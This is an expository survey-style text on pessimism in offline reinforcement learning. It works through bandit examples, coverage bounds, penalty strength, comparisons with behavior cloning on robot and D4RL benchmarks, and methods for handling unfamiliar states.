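In a problem small enough to store in a table, the penalty for each step is roughly a constant divided by the square root of the number of records of that step. If the constant is 1 and the optimal path has three steps, with 100, 100 and 4 records, the penalties are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The learned policy then loses at most twice their sum, or 1.4 out of a possible 3. Most of that comes from the step with four records, and adding a million records of steps outside this path would not reduce it.

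Because the bound depends only on uncertainty along the optimal path, the learned policy can be much better than the behavior policy. A physician may have prescribed a poor treatment thousands of times and a good one a hundred times, but only the hundred records of the good treatment affect the bound. Jin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For any algorithm, at least one such problem and dataset exist for which the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal path. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows with the number of features and steps.

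The result doesn't require the data to cover everything, but it does require the recorded rewards and next states to depend only on the recorded state and action. If physicians chose treatments partly on symptoms that they never wrote down, this condition fails, and more records of the same kind won't fix it. The penalty must also bound the error, which is hard to establish for a neural network. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, warns that applying the linear bounds to features from an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence.

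### A choice among three actions

A bandit problem, which is a single decision with no later steps, shows what the penalty does. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action with n trials has a penalty of 1/√n. For an action with no trials, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sets the average reward to 0 and the penalty to 1.

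| Action | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | set to 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The pessimistic agent takes A. If B's true average is 0.70, the agent gives up 0.20 at every decision, or 200 over a thousand decisions. If the four trials were lucky and B's true average is 0.30, the agent avoids losing the same amount. If C's true average is 0.90, the agent gives up 0.40 each time, but the dataset would look the same if C's true average were zero.

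Since the possible loss and the possible saving on B are equal, the example alone doesn't favor caution. The case for the penalty depends on there being many actions like B, as with the nine unsupported actions in the earlier example. Suppose there are 30 rarely tried actions that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Each has about an 8 per cent chance of averaging 0.75 or more over four trials, so the chance that at least one does is about 93 per cent. An agent that goes by averages will usually choose an action with an expected reward of 0.30 over A.

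Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this failure can occur more generally. For any dataset size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90 per cent of the records, yet choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data still gives an expected reward nearly 0.3 below that of the best action.

The penalty has to grow with the number of actions. There is a 22 per cent chance that at least one of those 30 actions yields a reward all four times, which gives it a score of 0.50 and puts it ahead of A. The penalty in the theorems therefore includes the logarithm of the number of actions.

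If B's average stays at 0.70, B overtakes A at 12 trials, when its score is 0.70 − 1/√12, or about 0.41. At 11 trials its score is just under 0.40. The threshold depends on how much confidence the designer wants. For 95 per cent confidence in all three estimates at once, the formula that Rashidinejad and colleagues use gives a penalty of about 1.55/√n, and B then needs 20 trials.

The variability of the rewards also matters, because a penalty based only on counts is needlessly harsh in a predictable environment. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews penalties that combine the observed variance with a smaller term proportional to 1/n. If each action gave the same reward in every trial, only the 1/n term would remain, and B would overtake A at five trials (ignoring constants and logarithms).

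For a single decision the proof of the guarantee takes one line. Write r for an action's true average, r̂ for its recorded average and b for its penalty. Let i be the action the agent chooses and j any other action. If every true average lies within b of the recorded one, then

rⱼ − rᵢ ≤ rⱼ − (r̂ᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ rⱼ − (r̂ⱼ − bⱼ) ≤ 2bⱼ

The first inequality holds because the chosen action is worth at least its score, the middle one because its score is at least as high as that of j, and the last because r̂ⱼ is at most bⱼ below rⱼ. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a folklore result that holds for any choice based on data. In the example, the agent is guaranteed to do at most 0.20 worse than A. The corresponding bound for B is 1.00, which guarantees nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1.

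### How much the data must cover

To extend the result to whole policies, Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well the data match one chosen policy π:

C^π = max over (s, a) of [ d^π(s, a) / d^data(s, a) ]

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of time π would spend on a state-action pair, and d^data(s, a) is the pair's share of the data. This ratio measures single-policy coverage, with lower values meaning better coverage. It equals 1 if the data come from π, and it is infinite if π ever does something outside the support. The ratio is 1.04 for action A (104/100), 26 for B (104/4) and infinite for C. With N records, the loss relative to π is at most of the order of √(C^π/N). This gives 0.10 for A and 0.50 for B, the same as their penalties.

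The ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose the behavior policy flips a coin between two actions at each of ten steps, and every sequence of choices leads to a different state. A policy that follows one particular sequence then has a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at the last step, even though the behavior policy tried both actions equally often in every state it visited.

Older theory required the data to cover every policy. Yin and colleagues rank the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest: the data include every reachable state-action pair, the ratio is limited for all policies at once, or the data cover a single optimal policy. They describe the last as arguably the weakest assumption that still allows a learner to find the optimal value accurately. Under the strongest assumption, a method with no penalty already achieves the best possible worst-case rate, so pessimism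 helps most when the data are incomplete.

The same guarantee holds for every comparison policy at once, not just the optimal one, so the agent competes with whichever policy best combines high value and good coverage. If the optimal policy relies on actions that are missing from the data, its ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound relative to it. Yin and colleagues give the example of a mediocre doctor who always gives certain patients the same treatment. Even an infinite number of that doctor's records might not reveal the best treatment for those patients.

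Steier goes further and writes that improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the ratio for the optimal policy is infinite. That is too strong if improvement means doing better than the behavior policy. If C is the best of the three actions, the ratio for the optimal policy is infinite, but an agent that always takes A still does better than a behavior policy that mixes A with something worse. Steier's practical advice is sounder. He recommends estimating the coverage before trying to improve a policy, and not deploying the result if coverage is poor.

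### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, make the case for pessimism from a general fact about decisions. Suppose somebody picks the option with the highest estimated value f̂, but cares about the true value f. If x* is the best option and x̂ the chosen one, then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of [ (f(x*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − f̂(x)) ] + max over x of [ f̂(x) − f(x) ]

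The minimum is small as long as one reasonably good policy has an estimate that is not much too low, but the maximum is small only if no policy has an estimate that is much too high. Among a thousand policies, underrating most of the good ones does little harm if one of them keeps a fair estimate, whereas a single badly overrated policy can end up being chosen.

An algorithm that does not adjust its estimates for uncertainty needs data about every policy, because it might overrate any policy with little data. Even unlimited data from a near-optimal policy is not enough, since the values of the other policies remain as uncertain as before. This fits the early experiments, in which algorithms without such an adjustment failed on expert data.

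Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks will often come close to this worst case. They describe the set of policies as a pyramid, with an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and a few good ones. Most policies have little data behind them, so some will be overrated by chance. A policy chosen because it was overrated will probably be bad, since most policies are. This argument assumes that good policies are rare among the untested ones. If the behavior policy was poor and most alternatives were better, the same uncertainty would be a weaker reason to avoid them.

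They then add a penalty whose strength α runs from 0, for no pessimism, to 1, for full pessimism. With high probability the loss is at most

min over π of [ shortfall(π) + (1 + α) · u(π) ] + (1 − α) · max over π of u(π)

where shortfall(π) is how far π falls below the optimum and u(π) is the uncertainty of its value. If the optimal policy has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the least certain policy 0.5, the bound is 0.6 at α = 0, 0.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 1. It can never rise as α increases, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless say that the best α generally lies between the extremes. The lowest worst-case bound and the best result on a particular task can call for different settings.

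Their analysis is less favorable to behavior constraints. They treat a penalty on distance from the behavior policy as an uncertainty penalty that measures uncertainty very crudely. It ignores how many records an action has, so even infinite data need not lead to the optimal policy. In their version of such a penalty, the algorithm becomes identical to imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The difference from penalizing uncertainty directly is greatest for a dataset with a few expert demonstrations and a large amount of random behavior. Imitation gets worse as random data are added, while an algorithm that penalizes uncertainty directly can keep acting much like the expert.

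### Expert data and broad data

The coverage ratio also links imitation to offline reinforcement learning. The ratio for the optimal policy, C*, is 1 when the data come from an optimal expert, and it rises as data from other behavior are mixed in. Rashidinejad and colleagues asked whether one pessimistic algorithm could do as well as possible at every value of C* without being given the value.

For a single decision, the pessimistic rule is not optimal for every value of C*. When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, so the agent can find it by choosing the most common action and ignoring the rewards. If the best action makes up 80 per cent of 100 records, the chance that another action is more common is less than one in a billion, yet the bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is still about 0.11, before constants and logarithms. When C* is above 2, choosing the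 most common action can fail completely, and pessimism achieves the best possible rate. A very large penalty makes the pessimistic rule choose the most common action, but no single penalty setting is best both below and above 2.

Pessimism does better when there are several situations and a separate decision in each. With S situations, its loss is of the order of

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N

and no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. For ten situations and 10,000 records, the expression is 0.001 at C* = 1 and about 0.033 at C* = 2. With expert data, cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten times as many records. With broader data it takes about a hundred times as many. The small loss in the expert case is relative to an expert who is already optimal. If the expert isn't optimal, a low ratio for the expert's policy only helps the agent to match the expert.

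For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove similar rates but leave a gap between their upper bound for the pessimistic algorithm and their lower bound for any algorithm. They conjecture that pessimism is optimal here too. The bounds are also too loose to certify a real policy. With ten states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, total reward ranges from 0 to 100. Under the upper bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 takes about two billion records, while the lower bound does not rule out that the best possible algorithm could do so with about 100,000. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors. These results are better evidence of how loss depends on coverage than of how much data a hospital or a car maker would need.

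### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues challenged the idea that these results single out pessimism. They studied bandit rules that give each action the score

r̂ + α/√n

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, α = 0 a neutral one that ranks actions by their averages, and a positive α an optimistic one that favors rarely tried actions. In the three-action example, α = 1 gives A a score of 0.60 and B a score of 1.20, so the optimistic agent takes B. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too far from zero. This means that no rule has a substantially smaller loss on the problem where it does worst. The result includes optimistic rules, even though optimism seems perverse for an agent that can't explore.

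This is because both pessimism and optimism can fail. For a fixed number of trials of each action, the least-tried action might be the best one, which a pessimist would wrongly avoid, or a bad one that looked good by chance, which an optimist would wrongly choose. In both cases the loss is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of times that action was tried.

No rule is best on every problem either. Suppose two problems are mirror images, with action 1 better in one and action 2 better in the other. A rule that leans towards one action has an extremely small loss on the problem where that action is better, but no rule can achieve such a small loss on both. Xiao and colleagues show that for any rule, there are problems on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another minimax-optimal rule.

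There are practical grounds for preferring pessimism. It works well if at least one good action has been tried many times, whereas optimism needs every worse action to have been tried many times. In simulations with two actions, each rule was best on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, pessimism soon became the best rule on nearly all of them. This result assumes that the well-tried actions are a random selection. Records from competent people should favor pessimism more strongly, while records from someone who consistently avoided the good actions would favor optimism.

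Xiao and colleagues also describe a standard that favors pessimism. It divides an agent's loss by the error in estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. Suppose A is worth 0.50, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and B's value has an uncertainty of 0.50. If B is worth 0.30, an agent that takes B loses 0.20, which is twice the uncertainty about A. If B is worth 0.70, an agent that takes A also loses 0.20, but that is only 0.4 times the uncertainty about B. The standard therefore gives less weight to a loss when the best action is poorly recorded. Under it, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while neutral and optimistic rules can do far worse. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues also measures loss against uncertainty along the optimal path, so their claim that pessimism is optimal does not contradict the result on minimax loss.

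Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, reply that pessimism remains an effective way to get guarantees relative to covered policies, whatever its standing on the minimax test. In their setting, an agent chooses an action in each of n rounds but sees only the reward of another action, which a fixed behavior policy has chosen. The rewards may change from round to round in the most damaging way. With a slightly pessimistic estimate of rewards, the agent's total shortfall against a comparison policy π is at most

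√( 2 · C · n · log K ), where C = Σ over a of π(a)/π_β(a)

K is the number of actions and π_β is the behavior policy. For a policy that always takes one action, C is the same ratio as before. The standard analysis without pessimism gives a bound that depends on the rarest action, even when the comparison policy never uses it. If the behavior policy chooses the comparison action 50 per cent of the time and the rarest action 1 per cent of the time, that bound is about seven times larger, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gabbianelli and colleagues say their results do not settle whether pessimism is the best approach.

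The estimate is pessimistic only because rewards in this setting are never negative, so shrinking the reward of rarely seen actions towards zero moves it towards the lowest possible value. The same shrinkage applied to losses makes rarely seen actions look better than they are. Costs in a constrained Markov decision process are losses, so a designer who wants pessimism about safety has to raise the estimates of uncertain costs.

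## When does pessimism fail to improve on the data?

A pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the data cover well, but the best of those policies may be little better than the behavior policy, which produced the data. A large penalty on unfamiliar actions can also limit improvement, because the learned policy moves closer to the behavior policy as the penalty grows. In the limit, the agent ignores the rewards and imitates the behavior policy.

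### From improvement to cloning

The limit is easiest to see in BRAC's policy regularization. With a KL penalty of strength α, the solution in each state is

π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/α ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts with its share of the data, and the formula multiplies that share by a factor that rises with the action's value. When α is very large, the factor is close to 1 for every action and only π_β remains.

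Suppose the behavior policy takes a good action 1 per cent of the time, and this action is worth 1 more than any alternative.

| Penalty strength α | How often the learned policy takes the good action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

At α = 1, the agent takes the best action less than 3 per cent of the time, even though it has valued that action correctly. An action with probability p in the data needs an advantage of at least α · ln((1 − p)/p) to reach a 50 per cent share. That is 2.2α for a 10 per cent action, 4.6α for a 1 per cent action and 6.9α for a 0.1 per cent action. Under a pure support constraint, which has no such requirement, the agent would always choose the good action if the threshold were below 1 per cent, but could not choose it at the threshold of 0.05 from the BEAR example.

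Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, place these rules on a single scale. They add a second setting, λ, and make the policy proportional to exp(Q/α) · π_β^(λ/α). At λ = 0, only the behavior policy's support matters, not its probabilities. At λ = α, the formula is the one above, and at much larger values it approaches a form of cloning. With α fixed at 0.1, the good action's share is 99.6 per cent at λ = 0.1, 69 per cent at λ = 0.2 and 2.2 per cent at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.5 it is practically zero, lower than in the data, because the formula raises each behavior-policy probability to the fifth power, which makes the most common actions dominate.

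An agent that learns only from recorded actions can also stay with common, poor ones. In *ISEP*, Chen, Zhu and Ji (2026) gave an agent a single decision, picking a point on a plane. They put 90 per cent of the samples around a mediocre location and 10 per cent around the best one, with low rewards in between. A version of their algorithm that estimated values only for recorded actions, much as IQL does, stayed at the mediocre location. They designed this problem to motivate their own method, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

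### Why the strength is hard to set

Whether α is small enough to avoid this failure depends on the scale of the rewards, because α is in the same units as the Q-values. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, and in the example either change raises how often the policy takes the good action from 2.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

A weak penalty also lets the agent act on errors in the Q-values, which are least reliable for rare actions. If the state occurs 100 times in the data, the good action appears about once. With the 1/√n penalty from the three-action example, its uncertainty is 1, as large as its apparent advantage. If that advantage is an error, an agent with α = 0.1 takes a worthless action 99.6 per cent of the time. The right α therefore depends on how accurate the Q-values are, which is hard to check without acting.

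Like Wu and colleagues, researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by testing the trained policies, which makes their results look better than a real offline project could expect. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tried six settings per algorithm and used the environment to choose among them. The performance of an ordinary actor-critic algorithm often improved at first and then collapsed, and a strong enough penalty could prevent the collapse. But when the penalty was strong, all their algorithms performed about the same, because none of them could move far from the behavior policy.

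Even the choice of when to stop training is hard to make well offline. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the best policy from each training run with the final policy and the policy with the lowest error on held-out data, both of which can be picked without trials. These policies did 10 to 100 per cent worse than the best ones.

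Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, measured the trade-off on a physical robot hand. Their setting is not offline reinforcement learning, since the agent practices in a simulator, but it has a similar problem: an unconstrained agent exploits errors in the simulator, and a cloning penalty keeps it close to a policy trained on real demonstrations. The original policy succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues tested five penalty weights:

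- At a weight of 10, training collapsed even in simulation.
- At 100, the agent learned a dangerous strategy far from the demonstrations.
- At 10,000, it succeeded in 60 per cent of real trials.
- At 100,000, it kept the failures of the original policy.

Their own method restricts the agent to actions that the original policy can generate, plus a small correction, and it succeeded in every trial. The best cloning penalty doubled the success rate, but the robot still failed in 40 per cent of trials. Finding that penalty also required real trials with policies that behaved dangerously.

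### One strength for every state

A well-chosen α can still be wrong in most states because it sets one penalty strength for all of them. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, give the example of driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them poor. An agent should copy the data closely at the light and be selective on the ramp, which requires different penalty strengths.

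The formula shows how severe the conflict can be. Suppose there are two kinds of state:

- **Corridor.** The behavior policy swerves 1 per cent of the time. Swerving hits the wall, but because of an error its estimated value is 1 higher than that of going straight.
- **Room.** The behavior policy moves in five directions equally often, and the best direction is worth 0.2 more than the others.

Keeping the chance of a swerve below 5 per cent requires an α of at least 0.61. With α at 0.61, the agent takes the best direction in the room about 26 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 20 per cent in the data. Taking that direction 90 per cent of the time requires an α of about 0.056, but the agent then swerves into the wall almost every time it enters the corridor.

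Singh and colleagues built a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded paths mostly lead toward the goal in the hallways but wander in the rooms. The researchers tested CQL and advantage-weighted regression, which clones recorded actions with more weight on the better ones, and tuned both by running the policies in the maze. Both got stuck in the rooms because they copied the wandering. With less pessimism, they hit the walls in the hallways. A modified CQL that varies the strength of its pessimism between states reached the goal 80 per cent of the time.

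They also proved a limit on what tuning can achieve. For a policy π, let D(s) be its divergence from the behavior policy in state s and μ(s) the state's share of the data. Their measure of unevenness is

C_diff = E over s₁, s₂ from π of [ ( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )² ]

A policy that departs from the data by the same amount everywhere has a C_diff of zero if the data cover all states equally, however large the departure. A policy that matches the data in the hallways but departs far from it in the rooms has a high C_diff. For a given level of safety, a higher C_diff requires a larger α, which lowers the upper limit on improvement. This holds even with the best choice of α.

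The practical effect was smaller than the maze suggests. Singh and colleagues made four uneven datasets for a simulated four-legged robot navigating larger mazes. On the two most uneven, the modified CQL scored 73 and 53, against 55 and 42 for ordinary CQL. On the other two, it scored 74 and 45, against 73 and 50. BEAR, which aims to constrain only the support, scored zero on all four, so a support constraint does not guarantee success. For every method, the researchers kept the best policy from each run, judged by its actual performance.

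### Comparisons with cloning

If pessimistic methods improve on their data, they should beat behavior cloning trained on the same data. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on robot arms. The simulated tasks included lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). The reward depended only on whether the robot completed the task.

Some of the data came from a reinforcement learning program at various stages of training. The rest came from people controlling the robot remotely, in sets of either 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator or 300 by six operators of mixed skill. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Cloning with memory" uses a network that takes in recent observations as well as the current one.

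| Data and task | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Lift | 65 | 71 | 91 | 64 |
| Program, Can | 65 | 69 | 75 | 1 |
| One skilled operator, Can | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| One skilled operator, Square | 79 | 84 | 50 | 5 |
| Six operators, Can | 86 | 100 | 63 | 22 |
| Six operators, Square | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Paired success and failure, Can | 64 | 70 | 45 | 6 |

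BCQ improved on plain cloning when the data came from a program. On human data, both pessimistic methods, BCQ and CQL, did worse than plain cloning, often by a wide margin. Human actions depend on more than the current observation, which helps explain why memory matters so much. But lack of memory alone doesn't explain why BCQ and CQL did worse, because plain cloning has no memory either.

The last row of the table is the most damaging to the case for pessimism. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, throwing the can out of the bin. BCQ and CQL did worse than cloning on this data, even though they use the rewards, which show which half of the data to copy, and cloning ignores them.

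Results on simulated walking robots are more favorable, but copying only the best recorded runs achieves much of the same gain. Singh and colleagues list scores on six datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Across the six, plain cloning totals 296 and CQL totals 524. Cloning only the 10 per cent of runs with the highest returns totals 492. This captures about 86 per cent of CQL's gain over plain cloning and requires no Q-values.

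Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that using Q-values to improve a policy once could work better than using them repeatedly. Their one-step method estimates the Q-values of the behavior policy, which requires only recorded actions, and then improves the policy once under a constraint. Ordinary methods repeat these two steps many times, each time estimating the value of a policy that differs from the one that produced the data. On three D4RL datasets from partly trained policies, the one-step method beat cloning by 13 to 34 points, while a repeated version of the same algorithm beat cloning by about 5 points on each. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, also found that evaluating a policy only once was competitive on part of D4RL.

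Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to repeated rounds of improvement exploiting the same errors. In a small grid world, they gave one state a reliable reward of 1 and many others noisy rewards that averaged −0.5. With a finite dataset, some of the bad states looked good by chance, and each round of improvement moved the policy further towards them. The repeated method needs a strong penalty to stay stable, and that penalty limits how far it can improve. The one-step method usually worked best with a weaker penalty.

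The result reversed on HalfCheetah with random data, where the one-step method scored 7 and the repeated method scored 16. Random data cover many actions, so the value estimates are more reliable, and the behavior policy's returns are a poor guide to what a better policy could earn. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed in data from a partly trained policy, a small share of it was enough for the one-step method to score higher.

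### Comparisons with the data collector

For someone who already has a working controller, that controller is a more relevant standard than cloning. NeoRL-2, a benchmark released by Gao and colleagues in 2025, makes comparison with such a controller possible. Its seven datasets model practical problems in areas such as industrial control, nuclear fusion and medicine, with delays, outside disturbances and limited data. Han and colleagues report NeoRL-2 scores for several methods and for the policies that collected the data.

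| Policy | Average score over seven tasks | Tasks on which it beat the data collector |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | 60.9 | – |
| Behavior cloning | 62.1 | 3 |
| CQL | 56.7 | 4 |
| TD3+BC | 64.1 | 6 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 73.2 | 6 |

TD3+BC improves on the data collector by only 3.2 points on average. CQL's average is below the collector's because of one task, blood glucose control, where CQL scores 11 and the collector scores 74. Over the other six tasks, CQL's average is higher. A hospital that replaced its existing policy with CQL because of those six results would have made treatment much worse.

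Larger gains are possible with Han and colleagues' method, which adjusts λ during training, but the evidence comes from its inventors, who used three training runs per task and got widely varying results on some tasks. In their comparison on the benchmark's safety-constrained version of HalfCheetah, no method matched the data collector's score of 73.6. CQL came closest with 71.2.

### When offline learning should beat cloning

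Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, argue that these mixed results depend partly on the task and the data. They consider tasks in which the total reward is at most 1, such as those that end in success or failure. With S states, an effective length of H steps and N records, they bound the loss relative to the optimal policy as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

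- **Cloning:** (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- **Pessimistic learning:** √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

C* is the coverage ratio for the optimal policy and equals 1 when the data come from an optimal expert. Suppose there are ten states, 100 steps and a million records. At C* = 1, the cloning bound is 0.001, and no method, including pessimistic learning, can do better in the worst case without further assumptions. At C* = 1.01, the cloning bound rises to about 0.5, while the bound for pessimistic learning stays near 0.03. Cloning copies the expert's occasional mistakes, which can add up over 100 steps.

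These are upper bounds, so cloning may do better than 0.5 in practice. But a C* of exactly 1 is unusual, because people make mistakes and a robot may start from slightly different positions after deployment than during data collection.

Kumar and colleagues identify other conditions that favor offline learning over cloning, even with expert data. One is that the agent must act as the expert did in only a few critical states. On an empty road, for example, many steering adjustments are acceptable. An agent that learns from rewards can take advantage of this, whereas cloning treats every departure from the expert as an error. They also show that, on long tasks, an offline learning agent trained on sufficiently noisy data can do better than a clone trained on the same amount of expert data. Their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games support these predictions when the offline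 methods are carefully tuned.

Mandlekar and colleagues' tasks also had a single reward for success, and their data came from imperfect human demonstrations, yet cloning still did better. An engineer therefore cannot use the theoretical conditions to determine which method will work on a particular dataset. The theory relies on a penalty that matches the real uncertainty, which BCQ and CQL do not guarantee.

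### Joining pieces of different trajectories

The strongest argument for offline reinforcement learning over cloning is stitching, in which the agent combines parts of separate recorded trajectories into a better one. Suppose the agent starts at A, and half the recorded trips go from A through B to a dead end, while the other half go from C through B to the goal. A clone of all the trips takes the exit to the goal at B half the time. A clone of only the successful trips has no example of what to do at A, since those trips all began at C. Q-learning gives the exit to the goal a value of 1 and passes that value back to A, so the agent goes from A to B to the goal.

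Every step of the new route is in the data, so a support constraint allows it even though nobody has taken the whole route. A KL penalty at B is about 0.69α if the agent always uses an exit taken half the time in the data. Forbidding unfamiliar actions is therefore much weaker than forbidding unfamiliar plans.

One-step improvement can miss such a route. Suppose A also has a side road with a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The behavior policy earns 0.5 on average after reaching B, so the one-step method takes the side road. Repeated improvement values B by its better exit, which raises the value of going there to 1, so it takes the route through B.

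D4RL's maze tasks test stitching, because their data contain no optimal route. In Han and colleagues' comparison, IQL averages about 58 on the four medium and large mazes, CQL about 47, TD3+BC 3 and BCQ 2. All four methods are pessimistic in some sense, so pessimism by itself does not prevent stitching. TD3+BC pulls the policy towards every recorded action, including wrong turns, which may partly explain its low score.

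Data that do nothing for a cloned policy may still help an agent to improve, so the quality of the clone can be a poor test of a dataset. Yu and colleagues trained two robot policies on 70 good demonstrations of pinching a cube. They also trained one policy on 40 more good grasps, and the other on 40 demonstrations of missing or dropping the cube and then recovering. The recoveries did not improve the cloned policy. After practice in simulation within the range of each policy, however, the policy trained on recoveries succeeded 100 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the one trained only on good grasps.

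### Failures with other causes

Too much pessimism should keep an agent close to its data, so it does not easily explain why CQL had a 1 per cent success rate on the Square task when plain cloning reached 53 per cent with the same demonstrations. Something else must have gone wrong in the value estimates, the policy's training or the choice of settings.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) examines whether performance is usually limited by value learning, which produces the Q-values, or by policy extraction, which turns them into a policy. The choice of extraction method often affected performance more than the choice of value-learning method. For example, the weighted cloning in IQL did not make full use of the Q-values. Replacing it with an actor trained to maximize the Q-values directly under a cloning penalty, as in TD3+BC,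 often improved results substantially.

So scores for whole algorithms can be misleading. IQL beats TD3+BC in the mazes, but the two differ in both value learning and policy extraction. TD3+BC may extract its policy well but from poor value estimates.

Pessimism can also fail because of the policy's form, as in the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a policy shaped like a single bell curve spread into the low-reward gap between the two locations. Changing the strength of pessimism would not give the curve a second peak.

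Park and colleagues found another bottleneck, which is that policies often performed well in states like those in the data but poorly in other states that arose after deployment. Better Q-values for the recorded states do not fix this. A penalty on unfamiliar actions does not fix it either, because in an unrecorded state the agent has no familiar action to choose.

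## What happens when the data cover only a narrow range?

Unrecorded states are one of several kinds of gap in a dataset, and pessimism handles some kinds much better than others. Suppose a delivery robot learns from the logs of one building. The logs may leave gaps of three kinds:

- **Missing actions.** The robot reaches a junction that appears in the logs hundreds of times, but every recorded trip turns left there.
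- **Unfamiliar states.** Somebody bumps the robot into an alcove that no recorded trip entered, or small steering errors add up until it is somewhere new.
- **New environments.** The owner moves the robot to another building.

Most offline methods are designed to handle actions missing from the data, and they protect the robot from turning right because the value of that turn was overestimated. But the robot's logs can't show whether turning right would be better, just as the records of the doctor who always gives the same treatment can't show whether another would work better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) gives this as the reason fixed heuristics are very difficult to outperform using their own data. According to *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), randomness in the environment does not make up for the missing actions.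 A fixed rule may reach many different states by chance, but its records still don't show what a different action would have done.

### Unfamiliar states

A behavior constraint compares the learned policy with the behavior policy's probabilities in the current state. If 90 of 100 records at a junction turn left, the probability of turning left is about 0.9. There are no records from the alcove, so the same calculation there gives zero divided by zero. BCQ's generative network still proposes actions in the alcove, but without records these are guesses, and the constraint keeps the robot close to them whether or not they are sensible.

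CQL has a similar weakness, because it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only in recorded states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extended it to unfamiliar states. Their method, PessORL, adds another term to CQL's loss:

ε · ( E over s from ν, a from π of [Q(s, a)] − E over s from ρ, a from π of [Q(s, a)] )

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the data, π is the learned policy, and ν is a distribution concentrated on states unlike those in the data. The term lowers values in unfamiliar states and raises them in familiar ones, to draw the agent back towards the data.

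The effect in a table has the same form as CQL's penalty. Where the learned policy matches the behavior policy, CQL's own term is zero, and each value changes by

−ε · ( ν(s)/ρ(s) − 1 )

At ε = 0.1, a state that makes up 1 per cent of the data and 10 per cent of ν loses 0.9, while one that makes up 20 per cent of the data and 5 per cent of ν gains 0.075. The formula is undefined for a state with no data, as CQL's is for an action absent from the data.

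PessORL uses the disagreement between several models to identify unfamiliar states, much as MOReL does. A state's weight in ν is proportional to this disagreement times the exponential of the state's estimated value. If the models disagree equally about two states and one has an estimated value 3 higher, that state gets about 20 times the weight. The penalty therefore falls mainly on unfamiliar states with high estimated values.

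Li and colleagues prove that the learned values never exceed the true ones if ε is small enough relative to CQL's penalty strength α. They also prove that unfamiliar states have lower values on average than recorded ones if ε is large enough. The first proof assumes that the exact rewards and transition probabilities are known. They acknowledge that bounding the error outside the data is impossible without that assumption. The low value of an unfamiliar state is thus the designer's decision, not an estimate of what would happen there.

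The most direct test used two simulated mazes. The researchers trained agents on about 1,000 expert trips, all from the same starting point to the same goal, then started the agents at random points. In both mazes, PessORL did better than cloning, BEAR, CQL and an algorithm without pessimism, over three training runs.

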